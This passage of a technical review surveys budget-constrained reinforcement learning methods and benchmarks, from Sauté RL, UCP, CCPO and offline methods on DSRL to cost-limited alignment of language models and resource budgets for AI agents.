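In the goal task, even the policy with no limit had an average cost below 20, so it already met a limit on average cost, although some runs cost more than 50. Sauté eliminated nearly all of these runs and earned about 4% less reward than the policy with no limit. The CVaR method was in between, but it exceeded its own limit, because the average cost of its worst 1% of runs can't be lower than the 99th percentile, which was 33. In the arm task, the methods with a learned λ had not converged, so that comparison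 is less fair.

Sauté didn't always stay within its budget either. With a simulated car on the goal task, its average cost was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was 0. So at most 1% of runs had any cost, and those runs must have averaged at least 22, above the budget of about 20. Sootla and colleagues also report a few runs over the limit. They had made the task easier for a strict method by fixing the hazards' positions, because a random layout might leave no safe route.

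The Sauté paper acknowledges that the method doesn't prevent overspending during training, and it reports no tests with several limits at once. The penalty n also needs some tuning. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overspent runs, but values of 10,000 and above produced new outliers, probably for numerical reasons.

### Penalising the size of an overrun

Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that a strict limit is a problem for dynamic programming. Value iteration covers a limited number of steps, which is normally harmless because discounting makes later steps count for very little. But if a run has already used its whole budget, any later cost breaks the limit, however small it is after discounting, so no finite number of steps is enough to check the plan. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), which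 they cite, shows that dynamic programming can't optimise such all-or-nothing objectives in endless discounted problems. The objection is strong against the infinite penalty but weaker against the version Sootla and colleagues actually trained, where the penalty is finite and the Bellman equation holds.

Another objection is that Sauté penalizes every overrun equally, whether the agent exceeds the budget by 1 or by 50, so the agent learns little from a small one. A strict limit can also make an agent too cautious, because it forbids any action with even a slight chance of a tiny overrun.

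In the tests by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, however, Sauté's low rewards more likely came from difficulty in learning from the flat penalty than from excess caution. On one navigation task, PPO with Sauté and PPO with a learned λ both had an average cost of 21.1, but Sauté's reward was 6.2 and the other method's was 16.0. The random layouts in these tasks may also have contributed.

Their alternative, utility-constrained policies (UCP), limits the expected excess:

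E[max(0, C − β)] ≤ 0

The excess over the budget is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the cost stays within the budget with probability one. Requiring a zero average is therefore equivalent to the earlier strict limit, but training differs because the penalty is λ times the excess, so the score changes gradually with cost. The 2025 theory shows that dynamic programming works for any fixed λ.

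To calculate the penalty, the agent needs to predict the whole distribution of future costs, not just their average. Suppose it has 5 left in its budget, and its future cost is equally likely to be 0, 4, 6 or 10. The average equals the remaining budget, but the last two outcomes exceed it by 1 and 5, so the expected excess is 1.5 and the penalty is 1.5λ. UCP estimates the distribution with a neural network that outputs 100 quantiles.

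Like Sauté, UCP records spending in the state and trains with random starting budgets, in UCP's case between 0 and 30. It also learns a separate λ for each of 31 starting budgets. If no excess were permitted, λ could never fall, so a value that rose too high early in training would stay there. UCP therefore permits an average excess of one millionth. On a task where a car has to reach a series of goals, this change raised the reward at a budget of 0 from 13.3 to 26.2.

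The table compares versions of the method on the same car task, with a budget of 25.

| Limit | Training | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess (UCP) | All budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Expected excess | This budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | All budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average cost, no record of spending | This budget only | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

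Limiting the excess cut the share of overspent runs from 36.4% to 9.4% and reduced reward only slightly. Training for a single budget nearly eliminated overspending, so a policy that covers many budgets overspends more in this task. The same UCP policy earned rewards of 26.2, 30.1 and 32.2 at budgets of 0, 5 and 15. At a budget of 0, its average cost was 1.5, so it still overspent in some runs.

Overspending was more common in some other tasks. A simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit exceeded its budget of 25 in 39.5% of runs, though the average cost of those runs was only 27.6. An operator who needs a strict limit can't rely on UCP alone.

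UCP earned far more reward on the car task than PPO with Sauté (9.6) or PPO with a learned λ (14.8). But the method in the last row of the table, which uses an ordinary average limit, earned even more than UCP. Most of the advantage over PPO therefore comes from better standard components, such as the network that predicts distributions. UCP's own contributions are fewer overruns and an adjustable budget.

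Another version keeps a separate spending record and λ for each type of cost. In a harder car task, raising only the hazard budget from 0 to 25 increased the average hazard cost from 2.7 to 5.9, while the costs of hitting or moving vases barely changed. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theory as a key limitation. They have no optimality guarantee for the complete method and no theoretical explanation for why an undiscounted record of spending worked better than a discounted one.

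*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) proves guarantees for a related idea, but for long-run averages in finite models. The agent records its total overspending and receives a bounded penalty when that total rises and a bonus when it falls. With high probability, its total overspending after T steps is at most proportional to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on overspending per step is about a tenth as large after 100 times as many steps. The same rate applies to the reward lost while learning. The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, but it does need the rewards, the costs and how much room the limit leaves.

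### A limit on each action at run time

The driving shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, enforces a budget after training. It limits each action to an equal share of the remaining budget, or less in difficult traffic, and substitutes a safer action if necessary.

The paper proves that total cost stays within the budget if a safe enough substitute always exists and the step limits add up to no more than the budget. The second condition can fail. For example, if a car with a budget of 10 incurs no cost for the first 99 of 100 steps, its limits in light traffic rise from 0.1 to 10 and add up to about 52. The total still stays within budget, because an action within the limit can never cost more than what is left of the budget.

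The tests covered merging, highway driving, intersections and a racetrack, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, with a reduction of at least 83% in every task. The shielded network was compared only with the same trained network without a shield, so the tests can't show whether the budget formula works better than a fixed limit on each action. The results also don't include rewards, so the effect on driving performance is unclear. The shield is meant to block actions that bring the car too close to others, but in the highway task the minimum distance fell from 13.9 to 11.5, a puzzling result that the paper interprets as a sign that the shield intervenes selectively.

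The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of each action's cost and on the existence of a safe substitute. A car approaching stopped traffic too fast may have no safe action left, so checking only the next action can be too late. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by using value iteration to calculate future safety costs before the agent starts exploring. Its shield gives formal safety guarantees during and after learning, but it needs a finite model with known safety dynamics.

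## One policy for many thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Budgeted Fitted-Q covers every budget with a single model, but its updates may never converge, and it gives the same budget to every possible next state. From 2023, researchers found other ways to train one policy for many thresholds. Most learn offline, from a fixed dataset. An early exception learns by acting, and its main problem is that it can try only a few thresholds during training.

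### Filling in the thresholds between

Suppose an agent has gathered data with cost thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and an operator later asks for 30. The method of Yao and colleagues, Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), first learns to estimate values for the missing thresholds and then trains a policy on those estimates. It assumes that each Q-function splits into two parts:

Q(s, a | β) = ψ(s, a) · z(β)

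ψ is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, and z is an equally long list that describes the threshold. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, suppose z(β) = (1, β) and an action has ψ = (2, 0.1) for cost. Its expected future cost is then 4 with a threshold of 20, 6 with a threshold of 40, and 5 with a threshold of 30, which the agent never tried. All states and actions share the same z, so data from the whole task help the agent learn how values change with the threshold.

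The second part computes improved action probabilities q for each threshold:

q(a | s, β) ∝ π(a | s, β) × exp((Q_r − λQ_c) / η)

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. As before, λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and η controls how sharply the new policy favours the best-scoring action. Solving a small convex optimisation problem gives both numbers for any β. Supervised learning then trains a policy network, which takes β as an input, to reproduce these probabilities for many thresholds at once.

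In the risky-or-safe example, where the risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, suppose the old policy chooses each action half the time and η is held at 1. The new policy then takes the risky action with probability 50% at λ = 10, 20% at λ = 11.39 and 80% at λ = 8.61. Unlike with an ordinary penalty, each value of λ determines a single mixture of the two actions.

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five simulated robot tasks. They trained it with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 and evaluated it with 13 thresholds from 10 to 70, using five random seeds. One baseline was a standard method with a learned λ and the threshold added to its inputs. Another trained a separate policy for each of the three training thresholds and blended the actions of the two nearest ones. The table shows the average amount by which cost exceeded the threshold, counted as zero when it didn't.

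| Task | CCPO | Threshold as an extra input | Blend of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car, circling | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone, circling | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone, running | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest excess in every task but the last, where the blend had a smaller excess but earned about 5% less reward. Blending makes little sense for a drone because the average of two good motor commands can be a bad one. Doubling the number of trained thresholds to six reduced the blend's average excess over the first four tasks only from 16.72 to 12.49, compared with 0.69 for CCPO. Without the split Q-function, CCPO's excess in the drone circling task rose from 0.32 to 8.67, and its reward fell by a third.

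CCPO needs more computation than ordinary primal-dual training because it solves extra optimisation problems. It also must learn by acting in the environment, so it cannot be used where trial and error is dangerous.

### Asking a sequence model for a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), published in 2023, models recorded runs as sequences instead of estimating values. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. For every step of a run, the program adds up the reward and the cost still to come. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these two totals, the current state and a short history.

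To use the trained model, an operator enters a target reward and a target cost. After each step, the program subtracts the agent's actual reward and cost from the two targets. The operator can change the threshold just by entering a different target cost.

The weakness is that the network learns to match both the reward and cost targets, while in a constrained problem reward should be as high as possible and cost only has to stay below a limit. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse what the network would learn from unlimited data. It would choose each action in proportion to how often that action appeared in recorded runs that hit both targets.

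This rule can lead the model to choose a risky route because its cost was sometimes low by luck. Suppose one route always costs 1, and another costs 0 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise, for an average of 2. Both earn the same reward. If an operator asks for a cost of 1, the model takes the first route. If the operator lowers the target to 0, the model always takes the second route, because only that route ever produced a cost of 0, and the average cost doubles from 1 to 2.

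Bai and colleagues prove that the gap between the targets and the expected results is at most proportional to

p × (1/α + 2) × H²

where p is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, α is the smallest chance that a recorded run hits both targets, and H is the number of steps. With no randomness, p is 0 and the gap disappears. Otherwise, reducing α from 10% to 1% makes the bound 8.5 times as large. The factor H² is a million for a 1,000-step run, so the bound is only informative when surprises are very rare. As written, the inequality for cost limits how far the result can fall below the target, when safety depends on how far it can rise above it. The argument in the proof seems to work in both directions.

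The data often lack runs that combine high reward with low cost. Bai and colleagues therefore add three terms to CDT's training and call the result RCDT. The first gives more weight to recorded runs with high reward and low cost. The second favours actions with a high estimated future reward, and the third subtracts λ times the estimated future cost. λ adjusts as in primal-dual training, but with a reference level of cost instead of the budget.

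The reference level is fixed for each dataset. The operator still enters a target cost, but the same λ applies during training whether the target is strict or loose. In a test on a simulated swimming robot, the first two additions raised reward from 0.63 to 0.68 and cost from 0.30 to 0.82, on scales explained below. Adding the penalty lowered cost to 0.46 without reducing reward.

### Switching between a bold and a cautious policy

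Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train several policies from the same data and choose between them at every step. Their method, CAPS, works with as few as two policies: a bold one that maximises reward and ignores cost, and a cautious one that minimises cost and ignores reward. Each policy proposes an action, and CAPS then follows three rules:

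1. Keep the proposals for which the cost so far plus Q_c is within the threshold.
2. Among these, take the one with the highest Q_r.
3. If no proposal fits, take the one with the lowest Q_c.

Here Q_c is the expected cost of taking the action and then following the most cautious policy. An action passes if switching to that policy afterwards would keep the expected cost within the budget. With a budget of 1, the car behind the truck would overtake once and then follow, which is the best plan from the earlier sections.

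However, Q_r is calculated as if the agent will act boldly from then on, whether or not its budget allows it. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1. The bold policy proposes an action that earns 3 now at a cost of 1, and the cautious one proposes waiting at no cost. After either action, the agent can earn 10 more at a cost of 1. CAPS compares 13 with 10 and chooses the bold action, which uses up the budget, so the agent earns 3 instead of the 10 it would have earned by waiting. Chemingui and colleagues describe the use of Q_r as a heuristic. They also tried estimating the cost of each policy separately, but the estimates were often too high and made the agent overly cautious.

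Random transitions can also push the average cost over the budget. Suppose an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest possible future cost is 0 or one where it is 2. Its Q_c is 1, so it passes with a budget of 1. The agent still has a budget of 1 in the first state and may use all of it, but it must incur a cost of 2 in the second. The average cost can therefore reach 1.5, which is 50% over the budget.

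CAPS guarantees that, with exact cost estimates, the expected future cost is at most the remaining budget, or the lowest achievable cost if that is higher, plus (T − t)ε, where T − t is the number of steps left and ε is the largest difference between the lowest future costs of two states that could follow the same action. In a deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the bound is tight. With 1,000 steps left and an ε of only 0.1, the bound allows an overrun of 100.

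### Admitting only actions that the budget can cover

Brahmanage and Kumar use a similar test for actions but adjust the next budget to the state the agent reaches. An action is admissible if the lowest expected cost after taking it, Q_c*(s, a), is no more than the current budget. As in their rule from the section on finite models, the next budget is the lowest expected cost from the state reached, V_c*(s′), plus an equal share of whatever is left over. In the example with the free action, ignoring discounting, the next budget is 0 in the lucky state and 2 in the unlucky one. These average 1, so the agent no longer overspends. A starting budget of 3 would give next budgets of 2 and 4. The budget in the unlucky state always covers the lowest expected cost from there, so the agent never runs out of admissible actions.

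The starting budget works the same way. If half of all runs start in a state with a lowest possible cost of 2 and half in one with 6, the average lowest cost is 4. A threshold of 10 leaves 6 to spare, which is added to each state's lowest cost, so the runs start with budgets of 8 and 12.

Induction backwards from the last step proves that such policies meet the limit in expectation. If later costs average no more than the next budgets, the rule keeps the average total cost from the current step onward at or below β, even if the policy is chosen only to maximize reward. Training therefore doesn't have to balance reward against cost, and there is no λ to adjust.

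In training, the program first learns Q_c* and V_c* from the dataset, ignoring reward. It then draws a random budget for each record, no smaller than the Q_c* of the recorded action, computes the next budget and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the enlarged records. Every record remains usable, because a large enough budget makes any action admissible. The reward estimates also depend on the budget, which avoids CAPS's error of including rewards that the agent can't collect without exceeding it.

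The method gives up some reward in exchange. In the risky-or-safe example with a budget of 1/2, Q_c* for the risky action is 1, so the action is never admissible. The agent earns nothing, although choosing by coin toss would earn 5 on average and satisfy the same average limit. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule can exclude policies that meet the original constraint. They measured the loss in a small grid world where a linear program gives the true optimum. Their method stayed within both budgets tested. It earned slightly less than the optimum when the agent's moves were unreliable and matched it when they were fully reliable.

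The program leaves inadmissible combinations of action and budget out of the training data and relies on the offline algorithm to keep the policy close to those data. The trained policy doesn't check the rule while it runs. Brahmanage and Kumar found they needed no further penalty in their tests, but the proof covers only policies that follow the rule exactly.

They also tried the method on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In the most congested fifth of scenarios, a simulated ship had to reach its goal among recorded vessels, with a cost of 1 whenever it came within 555 metres of another ship. The human captains were that close 30% of the time. The trained policy reduced this to 26% and reached its goal in 88% of runs. CAPS reduced it to 23% but reached the goal in only 73% of runs. The other ships replayed their recorded paths and couldn't react. The results also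 don't show how behaviour changes with the budget.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most of these offline methods use the same benchmark, DSRL, published in 2024, which supplies recorded runs for 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one come from Safety Gym and related robot tasks with speed limits, and eight come from the similar Bullet Safety Gym. The other nine use the driving simulator MetaDrive and combine easy, medium or hard roads with sparse, average or dense traffic. A car earns reward for progress along its route and for stable driving. Collisions and leaving the road add to its cost, so the cost reflects actual danger more closely than the lane time used in the 2019 overtaking test.

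DSRL reports two normalised scores. Reward is scaled so that the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 1, although a policy can score outside this range. Cost is divided by the threshold, so a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The usual thresholds are 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety Gym group and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two. With a threshold of 10, a driving policy therefore counts as safe even if it averages 10 units of cost per drive.

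The published score is normally an average over all three thresholds, which can hide a violation of one of them. On a driving task, a policy that ignored its threshold and always had a cost of 15 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the policy would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by 50%.

Chemingui and colleagues provide a more informative test. By the usual average, CAPS was safe in 34 of the 38 tasks and CDT in 19. They then counted the safe tasks separately for each pair of limits:

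| Limit (Safety Gym / other tasks) | CAPS | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 25 |

CAPS was safe in 28 tasks at the strictest of the usual limits, but in fewer than half of the tasks when Chemingui and colleagues halved that limit.

### Comparing the methods

Brahmanage and Kumar compared five adjustable methods on all 38 tasks, with three random seeds and the usual thresholds. The competitors were CDT, CAPS and two methods from 2025, Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic (CCAC) and LSPC. CCAC gives the threshold to both the policy and the value functions. LSPC learns a model of cautious behaviour and then searches within that model for behaviour that earns reward.

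| Method | Safe tasks out of 38 | Safety Gym: reward, cost | Driving: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CAPS | 34 | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| CCAC | 22 | 0.41, 3.18 | −0.06, 0.07 |
| LSPC | 20 | 0.34, 1.10 | 0.74, 1.24 |
| Brahmanage and Kumar's method | 38 | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.69, 0.81 |

In the driving tasks, CCAC had almost no cost because it made almost no progress, and its reward was lower than that of the worst recorded run. In Safety Gym, its average cost was more than three times the limit. LSPC had the highest reward in driving but exceeded the cost limit in seven of the nine tasks. That result depends partly on which version of the policy is used. The table uses the final version, whereas LSPC's developers tested the policy regularly during training, which requires a simulator, and kept the best version. When Brahmanage and Kumar selected the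 best version for both LSPC and their own method, both were safe in every task.

The perfect score of 38 also depends on the settings, one of which controls how strongly the estimate of Q_c* leans towards the lowest-cost recorded outcomes. Raising this setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.09 in a running task with a ball and cut reward from 0.58 to 0.16 in a running task with a drone. The published scores match different settings for the two robot suites, and a designer with only recorded data would have no safe way to find out which setting works.

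Results from different papers are hard to combine. Bai and colleagues used five seeds and left out the four button-pressing tasks, on which several methods do badly. The same method can also score very differently from one paper to another. On medium roads with dense traffic, CDT had a normalised cost of 0.29 in the CAPS paper, which is within the limit, but 2.41 in Brahmanage and Kumar's paper and 2.51 in Bai and colleagues', which are far over it. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers, although many authors copy some baseline scores from earlier work.

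Subject to that caution, RCDT and the method of Brahmanage and Kumar earned the same average reward, 0.69, in the nine driving tasks, and both were safe in all of them. On the 17 Safety Gym tasks that both papers cover, RCDT earned more (0.59 compared with 0.47) but exceeded the cost limit in four, while the other method exceeded it in none.

### What flexibility costs

A policy trained for one threshold has an easier task than one trained for many, so it should do better at that threshold. Bai and colleagues trained some competing methods separately for each threshold, so their results allow a rough check. One of these methods was TraC, which sorts recorded runs into desirable and undesirable ones and learns to imitate only the desirable ones. Another was FISOR, which looks for states from which the agent can avoid all violations.

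| Method | One policy for all thresholds | Safe tasks out of 34 | Reward: Safety Gym, Bullet, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT | Yes | 29 | 0.59, 0.63, 0.69 |
| CDT | Yes | 23 | 0.55, 0.61, 0.40 |
| TraC | No | 30 | 0.46, 0.61, 0.53 |
| FISOR | No | 28 | 0.42, 0.39, 0.36 |

RCDT was safe in one task fewer than TraC and earned more reward in all three groups. Judging by these averages, a flexible policy seems to lose little or nothing in safety or reward. But the methods differ in many other ways, and RCDT's extra reward may come from a better network or better training. Training the same algorithm both for a single budget and for many gives a cleaner comparison. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's car test from the previous section, the policy trained for a single budget exceeded it far less often than the flexible policy did, but earned about 10% less reward.

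Strict limits are where a specialised method might help most. The team behind CAPS later developed one for this case. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present O3SRL, which trains a policy for a single threshold by repeating two steps. It first replaces each recorded reward with

reward − λ × (cost − (1 − γ)β)

and runs an offline algorithm on the result for a short time. The discounted sum of (1 − γ)β over an endless run is β, so this is the familiar penalty on cost above the budget, spread over the steps. O3SRL then chooses the next λ from a short list, using an algorithm for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. This avoids estimating the policy's exact cost from stored data, a common source of error in earlier methods.

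Two values of λ can be enough. In the truck example, where the right λ is 1.6, a program that can choose only 0 or 4 could average 1.6 by using 4 in 40% of rounds. Chemingui and colleagues report that the version with two values matched or beat the best existing methods on DSRL, including under strict limits, and that using more than five values brought little improvement.

The largest λ on the list matters more than their theory suggests. They argue that restricting λ to between 0 and any positive maximum does not change the solution. But if the maximum in the truck example were 1, always overtaking would score best for every λ on the list, and the car would exceed a budget of 1 by 1.09. O3SRL would still provably approach an equilibrium, but that equilibrium would exceed the budget.

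O3SRL must be retrained for each new threshold, which may be acceptable for an operator with one strict limit that rarely changes. CAPS can change its threshold at any time, but it has proved much less dependable at the strictest limits.

### Thresholds outside the data

An operator can set any threshold, including one for which the data contain no suitable behaviour. The methods handle this case differently, and none can guarantee the result.

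CCPO handles unseen thresholds by extending the trend it learned in training. Its error bound assumes that values change smoothly with the threshold and applies only within an interval that the training thresholds divide evenly. The tests included thresholds of 10, 15, 65 and 70, which lie outside the trained range of 20 to 60. The published averages combine these four with the unseen thresholds inside the range, so they don't show how quickly accuracy declines outside it.

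If no recorded run combined the reward and cost requested of a sequence model, α is 0 and the bound is infinite. Bai and colleagues approximated this situation by removing the 40% of runs with the highest reward from five datasets. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, CDT's normalised cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64, while RCDT's rose from 0.08 to 0.75. For a hopping robot, both stayed within the limit, but RCDT's reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and CDT's from 0.61 to 0.27. These tests removed high-reward runs, but a request for an unusually low cost may be more dangerous.

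CAPS falls back on the lowest-cost action that its policies propose. This is sensible, but the data and the agent's estimates limit how cautious it can be, and CAPS doesn't warn the operator that the limit can't be met.

With Brahmanage and Kumar's method, a program could at least detect and reject a threshold that is too low before a run. Their guarantee requires the threshold to be no lower than the average of V_c* over the starting states, which is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The check depends on the accuracy of the estimate of V_c*, which comes from the same limited data. At the high end of the range, loosening the threshold may change nothing. In most of the DSRL tasks, a remaining budget of 15 already made almost every recorded action admissible, and a larger budget can't help the policy learn bolder manoeuvres that the data don't contain.

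## Budgets for language models and their agents, 2023 to 2026

The dialogue system in the 2019 tests chose from a few fixed moves. Its cost was easy to record because a simulated user either hung up or stayed on the line. The language models that replaced such form-filling systems can write any text, including instructions for a crime. When research on cost constraints in dialogue resumed in 2023, the cost was the harmfulness of a response, which no program can record directly.

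### Safe RLHF: a cost learned from human judgements

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. A single score has to cover everything people care about, so when goals conflict, the people comparing responses must decide which goal matters more. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal.

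In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm and privacy violation, and unsafe otherwise. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

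The team trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model's predicted probability that people will find response A more harmful than response B is σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). With scores of 2 and −1, for example, the probability is 95%. Adding 5 to every score would change none of these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A limit on C would therefore have no fixed meaning if the model were trained on rankings alone. The safety labels supply a zero point, because training also pushes the scores of unsafe responses above 0 and those of safe responses below it.

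Dai and colleagues limited the average cost of responses, as in a constrained MDP, because they considered the ideal, a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt, too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They set the threshold to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two. During training, they adjusted the Lagrange multiplier λ according to the measured cost, as in earlier primal-dual methods.

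Since safe responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3.

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the test prompts, according to human annotators. After three rounds of training, the final model, Beaver-v3, did so on 2.45%. Human annotators also rated it 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning nearly nine in ten comparisons with Alpaca. The team also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low and very high weights favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle ones still did worse than the adaptive λ.

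The constraint was only one cause of the improvement. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that produced harmful responses, then added those prompts to the training data. They held back a tenth of the attack prompts for the test set, so the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

Later work kept the separate cost model but changed other parts of the training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates of model and λ to systems that also process images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the memory and computing needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive λ with a fixed penalty.

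*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF, which gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. It uses the Seldonian framework, a set of methods that control the probability of returning a model that breaks its constraint. The constraint still applies to harm as the cost model measures it.

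### Setting the limit after training

With Safe RLHF, a new threshold requires a new training run. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the limit while it generates text. For any λ, their target policy is

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((R − λC) / η)

where x is the prompt, y is the complete response, π_ref is the original model and η controls how far the policy may move away from it. A binary search can find the λ at which the expected cost equals the threshold. The search needs only a small set of prompts, with several sampled responses to each. To change the threshold, an operator repeats the search.

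The simplest way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete responses and returns the one with the highest R − λC. In the team's tests, this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other inference-time methods and nearly as well as methods that retrain the model.

Best-of-N can exceed the cost limit even with a calibrated λ, because it picks the highest-scoring response instead of sampling from π_λ. Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless say that the calibrated λ has an exact expected-cost meaning for best-of-N. Suppose a model gives the risky answer from the earlier example (reward 10, cost 1) half the time and the safe answer (reward 0, cost 0) otherwise. With η = 1 and a limit of 0.6, the search gives λ = 9.6, and π_λ gives the risky answer 60% of the time. The risky answer then scores 10 − 9.6 = 0.4 and the safe one scores 0, so the best of four samples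 is the risky answer unless all four are safe, and the average cost is 0.94.

For methods that steer the model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the team describes the calibrated λ as a heuristic. This λ may also be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

### A harm budget that shrinks as the model writes

A limit on average cost still allows some very harmful responses. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that aims to keep every response within a budget. It treats text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, each new token is an action, and a cost function scores the partial text. InferenceGuard tracks the remaining budget with the same update as Sauté RL and applies a large penalty, n, once none is left.

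The language model itself doesn't change. A small additional network, the critic, reads the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. It predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget and how well it will do the task. Generation then repeats three steps:

1. Sample several continuations, each a block of tokens.
2. Assign the penalty n to any continuation that the critic does not expect to finish within budget, and score the others by their predicted quality.
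3. Keep the best few and extend them.

Working in blocks gives the program alternatives to compare. Ji and colleagues found that tracking the remaining budget did not help two methods that choose one token at a time, because the budget had no effect until it ran out, and by then the methods could not undo their earlier choices. InferenceGuard's own test is coarse, since a continuation with a predicted 49% chance of exceeding the budget passes as easily as one with a 1% chance.

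In tests with a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made much safer. The comparison methods used a fixed λ, and none kept every response within budget, though some had a reasonable average cost.

The 9% of Alpaca responses that went over budget don't contradict the words "almost surely" in the title, because the theorem doesn't cover the program's output. Like the guarantee for Sauté RL, the theorem relies on an infinite penalty, while the program has a finite penalty, a critic that can be wrong and a limited number of continuations. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but the raw scores of Safe RLHF's cost model can be.

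*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar remaining budget to robots controlled by a frozen model. According to the paper, a guarantee for a whole run would require error bounds that hold for every history the robot could reach, and a further argument linking the bound for each decision to the next.

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the cost model's score stays within the budget. Ji and colleagues measured success with a cost model from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues had found that a cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of responses as safe or unsafe. If a filter had this accuracy for harmful and harmless responses alike, and the language model wrote harmful responses 53% of the time, as Alpaca did, about 16% of the responses that passed would still be harmful, although all of them would meet the limit.

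Searching over many candidates can make this worse, because the search favours harmful responses whose cost the model underestimates. Budgeted Fitted-Q similarly favoured plans whose cost it underestimated.

### Costs that a program can count

Some budgets for text don't require a learned judge. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text by comparing the model with a reference model that the designer considers safe. The cost of each step is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any next token's probability exceeds its probability under the reference model. The program can compute this cost exactly, and unused budget carries over to later steps.

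If the total budget is K, the budgeted model is at most e^K times as likely as the reference model to produce any given text. With K = 3, a passage that the reference model would reproduce once in a billion attempts appears at most about 20 times in a billion. The calculation is exact, but the protection depends on the reference model rarely reproducing protected text.

Resource use is even easier to measure. An AI agent built on a language model may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a program can count its tokens, its calls to other software and its spending. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study one resource budget in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*. At every step, a small network called a router selects either a cheap model (GPT-4.1 mini) or one that costs five times as much per token (GPT-4.1).

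They trained the router to maximize success minus λ times cost. Ordinary reinforcement learning tended to produce a router that always used the cheap model, since a cheap failure scores better than an expensive one. To prevent this, they first ran each task five times with each model and sorted the tasks into easy, hard and intractable. They gave the router a bonus for solving hard tasks, and during training they compared each attempt with the cheapest successful one found so far.

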